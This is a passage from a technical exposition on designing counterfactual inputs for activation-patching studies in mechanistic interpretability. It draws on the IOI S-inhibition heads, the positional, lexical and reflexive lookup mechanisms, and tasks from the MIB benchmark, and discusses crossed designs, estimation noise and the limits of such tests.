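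A family can change several variables at once, and sometimes it has to. One task in *MIB* asks about the country, continent and language of a city. Changing the continent always changes the country too, so no family changes the continent alone. But replacing Berlin with Vienna changes only the country, replacing it with Paris changes the country and language, and replacing it with Tokyo changes all three. These rows are linearly independent, so if each change has a constant effect, subtracting the Paris score from the Tokyo score gives the effect of the continent. An interaction between country and continent cannot be estimated separately, because its column would be identical to the continent column.

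Varying the clean prompts also helps separate the two variables. In the additive example, suppose that some clean prompts have *p* = 0 and *t* = 1. Changing both variables raises *p* and lowers *t*, so the output moves by 2 − 1 = 1. Together with the earlier score of 3, this gives the weights 2 and 1 from a single rule for corrupting prompts. The researcher has to score each group of clean prompts separately, because the average over all four combinations of *p* and *t* would be 0, with each rise in one group canceled by an equal fall in another.

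The condition relies on several assumptions:

- The table lists everything the component stores that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts and affects the output.
- Its entries are correct for the prompts in each family.
- Each weight is the same for all the prompts, or the researcher is content with an average.
- The rest of the network is in the same state for every family.

The last assumption is more plausible for noising, which always patches into the clean run. Denoising patches into a different corrupted run for each counterfactual family, and a component's score depends on the rest of the run it is patched into.

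A table can also meet the condition but give estimates too noisy to be useful. Suppose one family changes both variables in every prompt, and another always changes *p* but changes *t* in only nine prompts out of ten. The additive component scores 3 on the first family and 2.9 on the second, so the weight of *t* has to be estimated from a difference of 0.1. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error of that weight is about 1.4, which is larger than the weight itself, 1. If the second family never changed *t*, the standard error would be about 0.14.

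### Crossing position and name in the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues ran almost the same experiment earlier, in an appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals to the name movers. The token signal indicates which name was repeated, and the position signal indicates where that name first occurred.

A crossed design combines every value of one variable with every value of the other. Wang and colleagues kept or inverted the position signal. They kept the token signal, inverted it, or replaced it with the signal for an unrelated name. For the clean prompt "John and Mary [...], John", the prompt "Mary and John [...], John" inverts only the position, and "Mary and John [...], Mary" inverts only the name. They then patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each set of prompts into the clean run and measured the logit difference:

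| Repeated name in the corrupted prompt | Same place as in the clean prompt | Other place |
|---|---|---|
| the same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the other name from the clean prompt | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They code each signal as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is inverted, with 0 for an unrelated name, and approximate the results by

$$LD \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

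The mean error is 7% of the clean logit difference. All six measured values lie above the fitted ones, so adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the error to about 3%.

The results resemble those of the toy component with a small interaction. Inverting both signals lowers the logit difference by 6.71, and inverting only the position lowers it by 4.54. Subtracting these two families' effects gives an estimate of 2.17 for the name, but the family that inverts only the name gives 1.78. The interaction is therefore 0.39 logits, small enough for the additive formula to be a fair summary.

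*MIB* repeats the experiment on new prompts, without the unrelated names, and finds 0.048 + 2.005 *S*ₚₒₛ + 0.768 *S*ₜₒₖ. In both studies, position matters two to three times as much as the name.

The benchmark's appendix also contains a mistake in describing these changes. It says that replacing the second "Nick" with "John" in "Nick and John [...], Nick" inverts only the name. But the repeated name is now in second place instead of first, so the replacement inverts both signals. The prompt that inverts only the name is "John and Nick [...], John", which the appendix describes as inverting both. The labels are easy to confuse because changing one word inverts both variables, while inverting only the name requires changing three. The mistake is probably confined to the text, because with those labels the averages of Wang and colleagues would give position a weight of about −0.1.

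It is less clear whether the two signals also occupy separate parts of the heads. The benchmark compares the effect of patching part of the heads with the effect the formula predicts. The best split of whole heads assigns position to 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to 8.10, with mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions so that swapping the activations along them has the predicted effect, lowers these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The square root of 2.08 is about 1.44 logits, nearly as large as the 1.54-logit change that inverting the name should cause. Some of that error must come from variation between prompts, which a formula with only four possible outputs cannot capture. Even so, the evidence that both signals affect the output is much stronger than the evidence for where each one is.

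### Three ways to look up an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed counterfactual inputs for a case where three possible mechanisms usually agree. The model reads a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and answers the question "What does Tim love?" It could find the answer in three ways:

- The positional mechanism keeps the place of the relevant pair in the list, here the fourth, and reads the answer from that place.
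- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and looks for the pair that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism keeps a pointer to the word "tea" and looks for that word in the prompt.

The third is useful when the question is "Who loves tea?" A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model cannot store anything about "tea" at the earlier position of "Tim". Another part of the model has to find the name first and pass on a pointer to it.

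Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token from a counterfactual prompt into the run on the original one. If the counterfactual prompt had the same list and simply asked about Joe, all three mechanisms would make the model answer "jam". They therefore rearranged the list as well, so that each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| Counterfactual prompt | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Answer already retrieved |
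|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same list; asks about Joe | jam | jam | jam | jam |
| Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea; asks about Ann | jam | ale | pie | pie |
| Joe–ale, Ann–cod, Pete–jam, Tim–tea; asks about Ann | jam | ale | none | cod |

With the middle design, they tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 groups. Earlier studies had explained such lookups by position alone, and the strongest evidence for that came from lists of two or three groups. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there, with the reflexive one dominating when the answer came first in its group and the lexical one when it came last.

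They also made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others. The model then consistently gave the answer the two shared. A study using only such prompts could have credited the whole behaviour to either mechanism.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the middle design cannot separate a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie", because both predict the same output. They therefore also used prompts like those in the last row, where the counterfactual answer does not occur in the original list. A pointer to "cod" then has no target, while a copied answer would still produce "cod". When they patched the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, Gemma-2-2B did not output "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, which rules out a general tendency to avoid words missing from the prompt. So the patched activation at the earlier layer held a pointer.

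They then varied all three indices freely, with 150 patches for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 combinations, and fitted a formula for the score of each candidate answer *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here *i*ₚ, *i*ₗ and *i*ᵣ are the places in the list that the three mechanisms pick out. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider for places in the middle of the list, and the other two terms are single spikes. On combinations held out from the fit, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer distributions, where 1 means identical. A rule that puts all the probability on the positional answer scored 0.44, lower than a uniform guess, which scored 0.50.

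That rule is a weak baseline, because a distribution with no spread scores badly whenever the model is unsure. The bell curve alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group is the answer, so adding the other mechanisms helps less than the headline comparison suggests. The formula also has no interaction terms, although the experiments did show interactions. For example, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one. The formula can evidently reach a similarity of 0.95 despite omitting interactions of that size.

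### Fixed counterfactuals in a shared benchmark

*MIB* uses a crossed design for multiple-choice questions too. Its hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the original question has the letters A, B, C and D with the answer in fourth place, and the counterfactual has E, Z, F and L with the answer in second place. Patching only the position should make the model answer "B", and patching the letter should make it answer "Z". If both questions used the same letters, both patches would predict "B" and the test could not distinguish the two variables. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS produced the predicted answer in 77% of cases for position and 95% for the letter, averaged over layers and types of counterfactual. Swapping the whole activation gave 44% and 61%.

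The benchmark's addition task shows what happens without such a design. The variable of interest is the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more. In one set of counterfactuals, the main difference from the original is whether there is a carry. The original 17 + 75 = 92 has a carry, and its counterfactual 11 + 71 = 82 does not. Removing the carry from the original also gives 82, so a patch that only copied the tens digit of the answer would pass the test. On these pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the result disappeared on randomly chosen pairs. For example, if the original is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, removing the carry gives 32, but copying the tens digit gives 72. According to the benchmark's appendix, the earlier result probably came from the tens digit.

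For IOI, the benchmark fixes eight counterfactuals for each prompt but compares circuits using only the one that replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name. *MIB* notes that this turns the task into choosing the indirect object over a random name, because the counterfactual largely defines the task.

Fixing the counterfactuals used in the test also favours circuits found with those counterfactuals. For IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching with these counterfactuals scored 0.03 on a measure of how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model (0 is best, and random circuits score 0.75). It scored 0.29 when the search used average activations as the corruption. *MIB* describes such a gap as expected, since the search with counterfactuals more closely resembles the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects a better circuit.

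*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which four teams entered ten methods. Several of the new methods reached 0.02 on the same IOI test. One team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training prompts, which is a sensible guard against noise. The organisers scored entries on a private test set with names and objects that the competitors had not seen, which protects against circuits that work only for particular names. But the test set uses the same rule for producing corrupted inputs as the training set, so a high score shows only that a circuit works on new names under that rule.

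One team made large gains in the part of the competition about variables, partly by using nonlinear projections. Those gains need a stricter test because nonlinear maps can fit an algorithm even to an untrained network.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that can use templates to generate corrupted prompts from a user's clean ones. This removes much of the work of extending circuit studies beyond IOI, but the template then determines the family of corrupted prompts, and therefore which variables the study can separate. A user may never look at the template.

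### Declaring the answers

A researcher who writes counterfactuals by hand usually has to commit to an algorithm first, to know what the model should answer after each swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the usual accuracy score depends only on that answer, not on how the algorithm reaches it. They therefore ask the researcher for a list of the answers a variable can produce and a rule for how those answers should change when the variable does.

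For a multiple-choice question with the options X, C, P and A, the list is those four letters in order. After the swap, the model should choose the same position it chose on the other prompt. If the other question has the letters K, B, Q and D and the model picks D, the swap should make it answer "A" here. The method reads the model's own choice from its probabilities, so no one has to know the right answer. It then pairs prompts at random and trains a small subspace to make the swap work. On the tasks from *MIB*, this did about as well as training on curated pairs with the same amount of data.

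Over many random pairs, the position and letter of the right option vary separately without a designer having to arrange it, so a subspace that carried the letter would often give the wrong answer. But random pairing can't separate variables that always occur together in the prompts. In the earlier example, where all positive reviews are about films and all negative ones are about hotels, any random pair that changed the sentiment would also change the topic.

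The form of the training objective also matters. For the carry in 17 + 25, the list contains the sums 42 and 32. If the objective compared only those two, it would not directly penalize a subspace that made the model answer 72. For arithmetic, Muratore and Mathis use another version of the objective, which rewards the model for keeping its probability on the listed answers.

### Reporting the tests and predicting a new family

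A patching score is an average over the population of prompts and interventions a researcher tried, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes that every study state that population. Changing the population changes the claim. In the additive example, a study that drew half its pairs from the family that changes both variables and half from the family that changes only *p* would get an average score of 2.5, which is neither variable's weight. Separate scores for each family are more informative than the average, and if a paper gives only the average, readers need to know the proportions.

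The same paper gives confidence intervals for such averages when each score lies between 0 and 1. For a half-width of ε with probability 1 − δ, the researcher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs. For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs per family. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance. A simple version that allows checking the result after every pair and stopping at any time gives about ±0.11 with the same 738 pairs. A refined version that adapts to the variance of the scores reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the paper's experiments.

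To keep scores in this range, the paper sets negative patching scores to 0. That would give a negative name mover the same score as a head that does nothing, so a study of negative name movers should rescale the scores instead. A narrow interval describes only the population that the researcher sampled and gives no information about a family that was left out.

Predicting the result for a new family before running it is a stronger test than drawing fresh samples from the old families. The fitted weights must determine the prediction, so the new row in the table should be a weighted sum of the existing rows. In the toy example, a researcher could fit the weights on the families that change only *p* and only *t*, then predict 3 for the family that changes both. A result of 3.5 would reveal the interaction between *p* and *t*.

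The same check can be run on the IOI data. Based on the two families that each invert one signal, the additive formula predicts 3.55 − 4.54 − 1.78 = −2.77 for inverting both, and Wang and colleagues measured −3.16. If an unrelated name counts as halfway between the original and inverted name, as their coding assumes, the formula predicts 2.66 and −1.88 for the two cells with unrelated names, compared with measured values of 2.45 and −1.96. The additive formula fits reasonably well, with errors between 0.1 and 0.4 logits.

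A held-out test can also vary something that is not in the table. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly changed the wording of each group, the pattern of mechanisms stayed the same, but it changed when they added filler sentences between the groups. As the filler grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. So the weights from short lists do not carry over unchanged to long ones.

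### Limits of a full crossed design

A crossed design separates only the variables that the researcher thought to list. In IOI, for example, swapping the opening names changes whether the repeated name came first or second, but also the absolute position of its first mention and the distance between the two mentions. Wang and colleagues tested absolute position by lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance the same. The logit difference hardly moved (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after), so the position signal does not depend on absolute position. Order and distance still coincide in that test. Adding words between the two mentions would help separate them.

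Even with the right prompts, several sets of variables can describe the same results. With two names, the four IOI prompts differ in the order of the opening names, in which name is repeated, and in whether the repeated name came first. Any two of these determine the third. Code the order as *O* = *S*ₚₒₛ × *S*ₜₒₖ, and the formula of Wang and colleagues becomes

$$LD \approx 2.31\, O\, S_{\text{tok}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

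which fits these four cells exactly as well. In this version, opening order has no effect by itself but interacts strongly with the name. Most researchers would prefer position and name because their effects nearly add up, and that is a reasonable preference, but the four scores do not force it.

An average can also hide differences between prompts. A model that used the lexical mechanism on half the prompts and the reflexive one on the other half could have much the same average scores as a model that mixed both on every prompt. The spread of scores within each cell would help to distinguish the two.

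The weights measure how the output responds to a variable, not whether the component stores it. If a head stores the repeated name but later layers ignore it on this task, the name would have a weight of zero in every family. To find such a variable, the researcher would need to measure a different output or choose another task in which the model uses it.
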